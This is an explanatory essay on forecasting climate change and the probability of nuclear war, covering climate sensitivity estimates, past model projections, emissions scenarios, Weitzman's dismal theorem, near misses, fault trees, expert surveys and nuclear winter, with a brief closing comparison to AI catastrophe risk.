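Arrhenius, a Swedish chemist, wanted to explain the ice ages. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (Arrhenius, 1896), he asked how much temperatures would change if the amount of carbon dioxide changed. He needed to know how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat from the ground, but he couldn't afford the apparatus to measure this, so he used another scientist's measurements of heat from the moon. When the moon is low, its rays pass through more air, and so through more of both gases. He compared measurements taken when the moon was low and when it was high to work out how much heat each gas absorbs.

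He then balanced incoming and outgoing heat for each band of latitude and each season. He assumed that relative humidity stays the same as the air warms, so warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. He therefore repeated the calculation with the larger amount of water vapour. Multiplying carbon dioxide by one and a half raised the temperature by about 3.4 °C, and multiplying it by one and a half again raised it by roughly the same amount. By this rule, doubling carbon dioxide raises the temperature by 5.8 °C, about twice the modern estimate.

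Arrhenius was far worse at predicting emissions. At the rate people burned coal in the 1890s, he expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to take thousands of years to double. It has risen by more than 40% in the 130 years since.

Later estimates were unstable. In 1963 Fritz Möller found that his answer changed so much with his assumptions that he called the whole theory "very questionable", according to Carbon Brief's *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*. Möller had balanced the heat only at the Earth's surface. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium* (Jeevanjee, Held and Ramaswamy, 2022) explains that this method fails because rising air ties the surface so tightly to the lower atmosphere that the two warm together, and their warming depends on the balance between the energy entering and leaving at the top of the atmosphere.

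In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald correctly estimated the warming caused by carbon dioxide, using a model of a single column of air. The model calculated how each layer absorbed and emitted radiation. Wherever the temperature fell by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the model mixed the air until the fall was 6.5 °C per kilometre. It ran until the column lost as much energy as it gained. In the model, doubling the carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 2 °C.

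The model also showed the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, getting colder. This gave scientists a way to test the mechanism, because a brighter sun would warm both the stratosphere and the air below it. Satellites and other instruments later recorded the cooling, though Jeevanjee and colleagues note that ozone loss caused much of the cooling in the lower stratosphere. They also point out that Manabe and Wetherald's estimate for cloudless skies is close to today's best estimate partly because some of its errors cancelled.

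When Manabe published a projection of warming in 1970, scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Anyone who extrapolated the temperature record would have forecast more cooling.

### Climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, after the oceans had caught up. If S is the sensitivity and the concentration rises from C₀ to C, then

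warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues) puts the carbon dioxide concentration in 2019 at 410 parts per million, 47% above its 1750 level, which was therefore about 280. It is now about 425, or 1.52 times the 1750 level. That is 0.60 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, so a sensitivity of 3 °C per doubling gives 1.8 °C of eventual warming.

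The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C so far. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the oceans are still absorbing heat, other greenhouse gases add warming, and particles from burning fuel offset some of it by reflecting sunlight. Because of the logarithm, exponential growth in carbon dioxide produces linear warming, so the formula does not go to infinity as von Foerster's did.

Most of the uncertainty in S comes from feedbacks. A doubling would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, and clouds and ice change too. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total is

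S = 1.2/(1 − f)

With a feedback factor f of 0.6, climate sensitivity is 3 °C. Lowering f by 0.1 reduces sensitivity to 2.4 °C, while raising f by 0.1 increases it to 4 °C and raising f by 0.2 increases it to 6 °C. Equal errors in f therefore produce unequal errors in sensitivity, and high sensitivities are harder to rule out than low ones.

In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences how reliable projections of global warming were. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would cause warming of near 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C. They looked for any physical effect that could make the warming negligible and found none. They also declined to forecast human society, saying they weren't competent to do so.

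According to the report, atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use kept growing by 4% a year, as it had until a few years earlier. Growth of 2% a year would delay the doubling by 15 to 20 years. Growth of 4% would have made emissions about six times as high by now as when the report was written, but they have only roughly doubled. The trend in fuel use was the only part of the report that readers could have extrapolated directly, and doing so would have badly misled them.

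The last column below applies each range to today's 425 parts per million.

| Assessment | Sensitivity (°C) | Best estimate (°C) | Eventual warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 | 3 | 0.9–2.7 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5 | 2.5 | 0.9–2.7 |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 | 3 | 1.2–2.7 |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 | none | 0.9–2.7 |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 | 3 | 1.5–2.4 |

The estimated range for climate sensitivity barely changed for more than thirty years, although computers became much faster. It narrowed when researchers combined separate kinds of evidence. In 2020 a team led by Steven Sherwood used physical studies of feedbacks, the warming since the industrial revolution and evidence from ancient climates. The team's account on Skeptical Science gives a likely range of 2.6 to 4.1 °C, with a less than 5% chance that the sensitivity is below 2 °C and a 6 to 18% chance that it is above 4.5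 °C. According to a note on an IPCC chart, the IPCC's 2021 assessment did not use the sensitivities of the newest climate models directly as evidence. Some of those models simulate faster warming than past temperatures seem to allow.

### How past projections turned out

A hindcast is a weaker test of a climate model than of a formula for prices, because modellers tune parts of their models to the past climate. A projection published decades ago is a better test. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with what happened, in that the 95% interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

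A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than it assumed. RealClimate (2019) notes that some old models assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, which would have spoiled the result even with perfect physics. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared warming with forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause:

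implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is the warming at the moment of doubling, which is smaller than the full sensitivity because the oceans warm slowly. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The most famous of these projections is James Hansen's from 1988, which he presented to the United States Congress. His middle scenario, which he called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it actually did, mainly because he expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of industrial gases. Adjusting for this difference reduces the overestimate to about 21% (1.54 ÷ 1.27), which is within the margin of error.

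The correction improves the record less than the increase from ten to fourteen suggests. Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 before and after the correction. Nobody knows the past forcing exactly, so the corrected test counts a wider range of projections as consistent with observations. Several projections from the 1970s also matched observed temperatures because two errors offset each other. They left out the delay caused by the oceans, which made the projected warming too fast, and gases other than carbon dioxide, which made it too slow.

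A forecast of no change is an easy benchmark for climate models to beat. Between 1970 and 2010 the world warmed nearly linearly, by about 0.18 °C per decade, and extending that trend from 2000 would probably have predicted later temperatures about as well as the models did. But in 1970 there was no such trend to extend, and the models correctly projected warming.

The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* offers a simpler check. In the forty years after Charney's report, carbon dioxide rose by 21% and the temperature by 0.66 °C, about what a sensitivity of 2.5 °C would produce. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation leaves out the oceans' delay of warming and the effects of other gases and particles.

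### Is warming speeding up?

Hansen and colleagues estimate that since about 2010 the world has been warming by 0.3 to 0.4 °C per decade, more than 50% faster than before. Extrapolations therefore depend heavily on which trend is used. From 1.4 °C today, warming would reach 2 °C in about 33 years at the earlier rate, but in 17 years at 0.35 °C per decade.

The temperature record alone can't show which rate will last. Some of the recent heat came from El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raised temperatures in 2023 and 2024. Some probably came from cleaner air, since China cut its pollution and new rules in 2020 removed most of the sulphur from ships' fuel, leaving fewer particles to reflect sunlight. Cleaner air can't keep adding warming once the particles are gone.

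Hansen draws the more worrying conclusion that if particles were offsetting more warming than scientists thought, greenhouse gases must have caused more warming, and climate sensitivity would be about 4.5 °C. The evidence is consistent with this. Allan and colleagues attribute between 1.0 and 2.0 °C of past warming to greenhouse gases, and between 0.0 and 0.8 °C of cooling mainly to particles, so the same net warming could result from strong warming and strong cooling or from less of both.

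Other recent work is divided. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi (2026), in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity*, assessed high and low clouds separately and also concluded that the sensitivity is higher. A team at ETH Zurich tested climate models against recent trends in temperature and the planet's energy balance, and found that these trends point to more future warming. IntelliNews put the increase at 25% in its headline, *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say*. But estimates of the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles are still about 1.8 °C when they include the record years of 2023 and 2024, the same as the IPCC's figure. The disagreement is over the size of known effects, and better measurements of clouds and particles could settle much of it.

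### Emissions scenarios and the dispute over RCP8.5

To project the temperature in 2100, climate modellers also need assumptions about how much fossil fuel people will burn. They take these from scenarios built with integrated assessment models, a kind of model that badly underestimated the fall in solar costs.

The best-known scenario is RCP8.5, published in 2011 and named after its forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. It assumed heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its designers meant it as a high-end case, but many researchers called it "business as usual" and so, much as in Nordmann's examples, treated a conditional projection as a forecast.

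Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in Nature in 2020 that the RCP8.5 scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario the same year by showing that it matched total emissions since 2005 to within about 1%. But scenarios that start from the same year hardly differ for the first decade or two, just as an exponential curve and a logistic one look alike at first. The argument about coal is stronger because it concerns the later decades, when the scenarios diverge.

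In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues dropped that level of emissions from the next set of scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026), they call it implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. Their highest new scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies, and their medium one assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new sets through the same simple climate model.

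| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Old highest (successor to RCP8.5) | 7,600 | 4.7 |
| New high | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| New medium | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| New low | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| New very low | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The ranges in brackets come from uncertainty about the climate, including its sensitivity. The range for the medium scenario is 1.7 °C wide, which is also the gap between the central estimates for the very low and high scenarios. People's choices therefore matter about as much for projected warming at the end of the century as uncertainty about how the climate will respond.

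President Trump responded to the removal of the old highest scenario by posting that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5*. He was treating a scenario as a forecast. Dropping the scenario does not change estimates of how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, and it is only partly a success for climate policy. Hausfather estimates that real progress on emissions explains about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference in warming between the old scenario and the path that current policies imply. The rest exists because the old scenario was never very likely.

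Under the new high scenario, warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate responds strongly, according to WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. For this reason, PBL, the Dutch government's environmental agency, sees no need to change the range that the Netherlands plans for (*New Global Climate Scenarios*, 2026).

The low scenarios have their own weakness because they assume a carbon removal industry that hardly exists. According to Hausfather, every scenario that limits warming relies heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. The total removed by 2150 ranges from 655 billion tonnes in the very low scenario to 2,360 billion in another. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it with forests. Nordmann accepted forecasts of warming partly because they don't assume new technical capabilities, which is true of the high scenarios but not the low ones.

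Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios, writing that "plausibility is a subjective judgment". They judge each scenario on the assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy, an assumption that is least realistic where warming is greatest. Some researchers assign probabilities to future emissions, but van Vuuren and colleagues think the methods involve too many choices that others in the field don't share. By contrast, AI forecasters regularly publish a median year for transformative change, though their subject has a much shorter record.

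### Likelihood, confidence and collapse

The IPCC uses two scales to describe uncertainty. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The confidence scale runs from very low to very high and depends on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. For example, Allan and colleagues find only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that people have contributed to the loss of ice from the Antarctic ice sheet.

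The two scales can apply to one statement. The IPCC says climate sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5 °C, but it has high confidence in the lower limit and only medium confidence in the upper one. So scientists would be more surprised by a sensitivity below 2 °C than by one above 5 °C, even though the stated chance of each is about the same.

The IPCC often gives no probability for the most extreme outcomes. The Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, could weaken or collapse. In 2013 the IPCC called a collapse this century very unlikely. In 2021 it gave no probability, but had medium confidence that a collapse would not happen before 2100. It also projected a likely sea level rise of up to about a metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It added with low confidence that it couldn't rule out almost two metres, because ice sheets might break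 up in ways that nobody can yet model well.

This language is careful but easy to misread. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read the IPCC's sentences took "very likely" to mean well under 90%. Readers could also mistake low confidence in an outcome for low probability, when it means that the evidence is too poor to judge the probability.

The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed in 2010 that scientists in this position should report what is possible and leave out probabilities. They would sort outcomes into three groups: those shown to be consistent with existing knowledge, those shown to be inconsistent with it, and those not shown to be either. Simulating an outcome on a computer isn't enough to put it in the first group, because every climate model contains simplifications known to be false. A planner assessing the worst case has to include every outcome that nobody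 has ruled out.

Ruling out an outcome requires careful analysis. In 2008, Tad Pfeffer and colleagues calculated how fast glaciers would have to slide into the sea to raise it by more than two metres by 2100, and concluded that such speeds were physically untenable. Such a result helps someone designing a sea wall, even without a probability for a rise of one metre or one and a half.

Betz's approach avoids false precision, but it gives a one-in-ten danger and a one-in-a-billion danger the same label. It also works best where existing knowledge rules out many outcomes. Physics limits how fast ice can move, so the range of possible sea levels is fairly narrow. Nobody knows of comparable limits on how fast AI could improve, so both an intelligence explosion and a long plateau would still count as possible.

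### Weitzman's fat tail and Nordhaus's reply

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that even a small chance of extreme warming could outweigh every other consideration. He called the result the dismal theorem.

Suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people who consume C. With η at 2, it is worth four times as much to people who consume half as much. If climate damage of size z reduces consumption from 1 to e^(−z), an extra unit is worth e^(ηz), which grows exponentially with the damage.

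The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption also depends on the probability of each z. People have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary, which leads to a Student's t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of z. Because e^(ηz) grows faster than any power of z, the expected value is infinite, and society should give up almost anything today to secure one extra unit. If people knew exactly how widely outcomes vary, a normal distribution might describe them instead. Its tail shrinks faster than e^(ηz) grows, which would make the expected value finite.

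The table shows this for η = 2. The last two columns give the value of an extra unit multiplied by the probability density of that much damage, first under a standard normal distribution and then under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Damage z | Consumption lost | Value of an extra unit | Weighted, normal | Weighted, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
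| 5 | 99.3% | 22,000 | 0.03 | 93 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 490 million | almost 0 | 150,000 |

The two distributions are nearly the same for moderate damage, where almost all the data lie, but their implications for more severe damage are very different.

Weitzman didn't believe that society should spend everything it has on the climate, so he set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. This makes the answer finite, but dependent on the minimum chosen. In the fat-tailed column, lowering the minimum from a 99.3% loss of consumption to a 99.995% loss raises the largest term by a factor of about 1,600. He concluded that economists who calculate an exact best carbon tax are hiding this choice from their readers.

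William Nordhaus, who had built the best-known economic model of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of consumption has to rise without limit as people approach having nothing. The second condition implies that people would give up nearly everything to remove any risk of extinction, and nobody behaves like that. In his own model, catastrophe also occurred only if climate sensitivity was very high, damage was very severe and governments did nothing as the evidence came in. An analysis that treats climate policy as a one-time decision leaves out people's ability to learn and cut emissions.

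Nordhaus was right that the infinite expected loss in Weitzman's argument comes as much from the assumed value of consumption as from the climate. Weitzman's practical point is harder to dismiss, because even a finite estimate depends on outcomes for which there are hardly any data. Very high climate sensitivity now looks less likely than it did. Weitzman put the chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C at about 5%, whereas the IPCC's 2021 range implies roughly that chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C.

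Weitzman's theorem also can't show which dangers deserve funding. He listed other dangers that might have fat tails, including asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". He set them aside because he thought a climate catastrophe was less improbable, a judgment for which he had to rely on evidence about the climate.

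## The probability of nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so researchers can't check an estimate of the probability of nuclear war the way they can check an old climate projection against the temperatures that followed. They instead base their estimates on the years without a nuclear war, the occasions when one came close, models of how one might start, and expert opinion. None of these methods gives a reliable number, yet few people dismiss the danger as imaginary.

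### What 81 years without a nuclear war can show

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for estimating a probability from past frequency. If an event happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

With no nuclear war in 81 years, the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

A similar calculation gives an upper limit. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of 81 years without a war is (1 − p)^81, which drops to 5% when p is about 3.6%, so we can reject higher values with 95% confidence. The record sets no lower limit, because it is consistent with a probability of zero.

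Both figures depend on assumptions. Laplace's rule treats every value of p as equally likely before there are any data, which implies a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, halves the estimate to 0.6%. Treating 1945 as a year with a nuclear war doubles Laplace's figure to 2.4%. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts counting in 1955, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, which would put the upper limit at 4.1%.

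The calculations also assume that every year carries the same risk, independent of other years. Hellman himself thinks that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk over 66 years. The political scientist Joseph Nye argues in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) that the risk in one year also depends on earlier years, and that war was less likely in 1963 because it had been so likely in 1962.

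The chance of nuclear war over a long period depends on how the yearly risk changes. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. But Nye cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, in which the risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year. The yearly risks then add up to 1%/(1 − 0.8), or 5% for all time. Both cases start with the same risk, so an estimate of this year's risk isn't enough to tell whether nuclear war is close to inevitable. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty", but no calculation of this kind could have justified that claim.

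### Near misses

Hellman thinks we can learn more from the years without nuclear war than we would by just counting them. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in some years the coin teetered on its edge first, meaning that war came close.

His example is the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000 and so looked like the safest airliner in the world. But its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the fatal crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the leaking fuel caught fire. An analyst could have studied the tyre failures and punctured tanks before the full sequence ever occurred.

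In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one of the crew, the captain thought that war might already have started and ordered his men to arm the torpedo, but another officer talked him out of it. President Kennedy and most of his advisers had at first favoured bombing the missile sites and then invading Cuba. They didn't know that Soviet troops there had nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. On the most dangerous day of the crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles.

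On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He doubted that the Americans would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

People disagree about how close such events came to war. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. With one such crisis in the 66 years Hellman considers, Kennedy's figure implies a risk of 0.5 to 0.8% a year and Bundy's implies 0.015%. Neither man knew about the torpedo. Hellman suggests a 25% chance that the captain would have used it, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to, but two officers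 are too small a sample to support such a precise figure.

Counting more near misses improves an estimate of the probability of nuclear war only when combined with a judgment of how close each incident came. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents but gives no overall probability. Suppose that only ten of them were serious and that none led to war. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/12 chance that the next one will, and with ten incidents in 81 years the yearly risk is about 1.0%. If all 60 were serious, the chance per incident falls to 1/62 and the yearly risk is about 1.2%. The two estimates are close because each extra near miss is evidence both that dangerous situations are common and that people usually get out of them.

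### Multiplying the steps to war

A fault tree divides a disaster into the events that must happen first. Analysts multiply the probabilities of steps that must all occur and add the rates of separate routes to the same outcome. Engineers use this method for nuclear power plants.

Hellman published a simple version for nuclear war in 2008, covering only a new crisis over Cuba. He explains it in a course handout, Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*:

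- Three events in 50 years could have set off such a crisis, which is 6% a year.
- One of the three did, so the chance of a crisis is a third of that, or 2% a year.
- Hellman put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50%.
- The last step is escalation to full-scale war. His published result implies that he gave this 10 to 50% as well.

Multiplying the factors gives a probability between 0.02 and 0.5% a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. But it is a lower bound only if the factors are right, and the second factor is based on a single crisis.

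In 2021 he estimated the risk of nuclear war from all causes only to the nearest power of ten. A risk of 10% a year is too high, because the world would have had only about one chance in a thousand of getting through 66 years without a nuclear war. He considers 0.1% too low, because the world would then survive about a thousand years, and some fifteen crises like the one in 1962, before nuclear war became likely. His estimate is therefore 1% a year. Bundy's odds would give the world an 86% chance of surviving all fifteen crises, so the argument against 0.1% wouldn't persuade him.

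*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) builds a more detailed tree for one type of war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. In the American system, operators hold a first conference when one sensor reports a possible launch. They hold a second if another sensor confirms it, and a third, which includes the president, if they have high confidence in the warning. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-stage alarms a year and either none or two at the second stage. No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage, but a Russian alarm did in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile.

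If alarms of type i arrive at a rate xᵢ per year, and each leads to war only if several safeguards fail with probabilities pᵢ₁, pᵢ₂ and so on, the total rate is

x = Σ xᵢpᵢ₁pᵢ₂…

and the chance of war in a year is 1 − e^(−x). Barrett and colleagues didn't know most of these values, so they gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from the ranges. The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with a 90% interval from 0.02 to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the median fell to 0.3%.

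The upper end of that interval comes partly from ignorance. For safeguards that have never failed, Barrett and colleagues used the same starting assumption as Laplace. Applied to a single case, such as the Russian alarm of 1995, this assumption gives a one-in-three chance that a leader would launch next time. They acknowledge their method is better at finding a range than a best estimate. Because the American military stopped publishing alarm rates, they also had to assume that the rates had not changed much since 1983.

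The tree is more useful for comparing policies. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. Cutting the risk by two thirds would be worthwhile whether the true risk was 2% or 0.2%, though the size of the reduction also depends on the model.

### Asking experts

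*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They included 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words to explain their answers.

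The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. A separate sample of the American public gave 10%. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of catastrophe.

The superforecasters' record doesn't show that their 1% estimate is better than the experts' 5%. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within six months, not twenty years. Even a perfect record on ordinary questions would be weak evidence of accuracy on rare disasters, because it takes many comparable cases to tell whether 1% or 5% is closer to the truth. As an early check, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict one another's answers, but participants could do that well and still all be wrong about nuclear war.

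Forecasters with good records can also disagree enormously. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight of them estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%.

The table puts the main estimates on a yearly scale, spreading the 2024 forecasts evenly over the period to 2045.

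| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | Any nuclear war | 1.2% |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war after a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Major nuclear war | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

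The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. A war could involve a few nuclear weapons and kill far fewer than 10 million people. But the methods also produce different results, since Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate for war from false alarms alone is twice Hellman's figure for war from all causes.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written by a committee of the US National Academies at the request of Congress, concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, and that expert opinion is often all that analysts have. The committee found the policy relevance of an overall estimate "unclear", and thought risk analysis more valuable for narrower questions, such as how reliable a country's stockpile is or which of two measures would reduce risk more.

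Some decisions require comparing large risks. In *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, Baum (2018) gives disarmament and launch alert as examples. Keeping missiles ready to launch may deter a surprise attack, but it leaves less time to recognise a false alarm. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* raises the possibility that nuclear weapons have prevented major conventional wars. Anyone who chooses between such policies is roughly estimating the risks, even without writing down a number.

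### The histories that survivors can observe

The record of years without nuclear war could also mislead because only survivors can study it. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anybody looking back would see no such war, however high the risk had been. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow.

Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 3%, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92% at the lower risk and 8.5% at the higher one. Seeing 81 such years would ordinarily reduce the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 8%. But if a nuclear war would have left no observers, and we consider only histories that contain observers, they are certain to see no nuclear war at either risk level, so the probability of the higher risk stays at 50%.

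Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. In an example from John Leslie, a prisoner survives a volley from a large firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same logic, long survival is evidence that the risk was low.

The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for dangers that would kill everyone, because even a large nuclear war would probably leave many survivors. If it halved the number of people who could later study the record, the adjusted probability of the higher risk in the example would be 14%, not much more than the unadjusted 8%.

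### Nuclear winter

The death toll of a nuclear war would depend partly on how it affected the climate. In the 1980s scientists warned that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, an effect known as nuclear winter. How severe this would be depends heavily on how high the smoke rises, because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years.

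In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed the fires would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, and found the world would cool by about 1.25 °C. In 2022 a team that included Robock estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming how much soot would rise. In their simulation, very little soot reached the stratosphere, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped after only 40 minutes, before a firestorm could develop. The two groups disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere,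 since they largely agree about what it would do there.

Oil and forest fires only partly test how smoke from burning cities would behave. In 1991 some scientists feared that burning oil wells in Kuwait would disrupt the climate well beyond the region, but the smoke stayed low. In 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed it and it rose higher.

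The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the effects from detonation to famine without new modelling. The committee found that uncertainty grows at every step and is greatest for the fires and their smoke and for how societies would respond. Suppose the amount of soot in the stratosphere is the product of four quantities: the fuel burned, the soot per tonne of fuel, the share lifted high enough, and the share not washed out by rain. If the estimate of each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, independently of the others, the estimate of soot could typically be off by a factor of nine.

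The committee also found that many older studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than the world now has. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, and recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists do, to find where the results diverge. Until they do, an estimate of 5 billion deaths is a projection that depends on its assumptions about soot, and nobody has grounds to rule it out.

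### Concern without an agreed probability

The case for taking nuclear war seriously doesn't depend on knowing its precise probability or on whether it would cause nuclear winter. Nine countries have roughly 12,000 warheads between them. Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of tests have shown what a detonation does to buildings and people. The 2023 National Academies committee listed seven kinds of route to war, including escalation, accident, unauthorised use and false information. For several of these routes, historians have documented episodes in which people went part of the way to war.

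Even the low estimates are alarming. Hellman notes that a modern nuclear power plant should have a catastrophic failure rate below 0.0001% a year. The superforecasters' figure of 0.05% is 500 times that, for an event that would kill at least 10 million people. A government can decide that better communication between nuclear powers is worth paying for without knowing whether the risk is 0.05% or 1%.

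The risk of an AI catastrophe shares some of these features. AI systems exist, but nobody has shown that any of them could kill millions of people or take control away from humans. Most forecasts of such a disaster assume more capable future systems. A nuclear war, by contrast, could happen with the weapons countries have today.

The effects of advanced AI are also less certain than those of nuclear war. There has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima from which to estimate the damage, and researchers can't calculate the effects of a superhuman AI as physicists can calculate a blast wave. They know more about the damage that specific misuses could do, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, because people have already carried out such attacks without AI.

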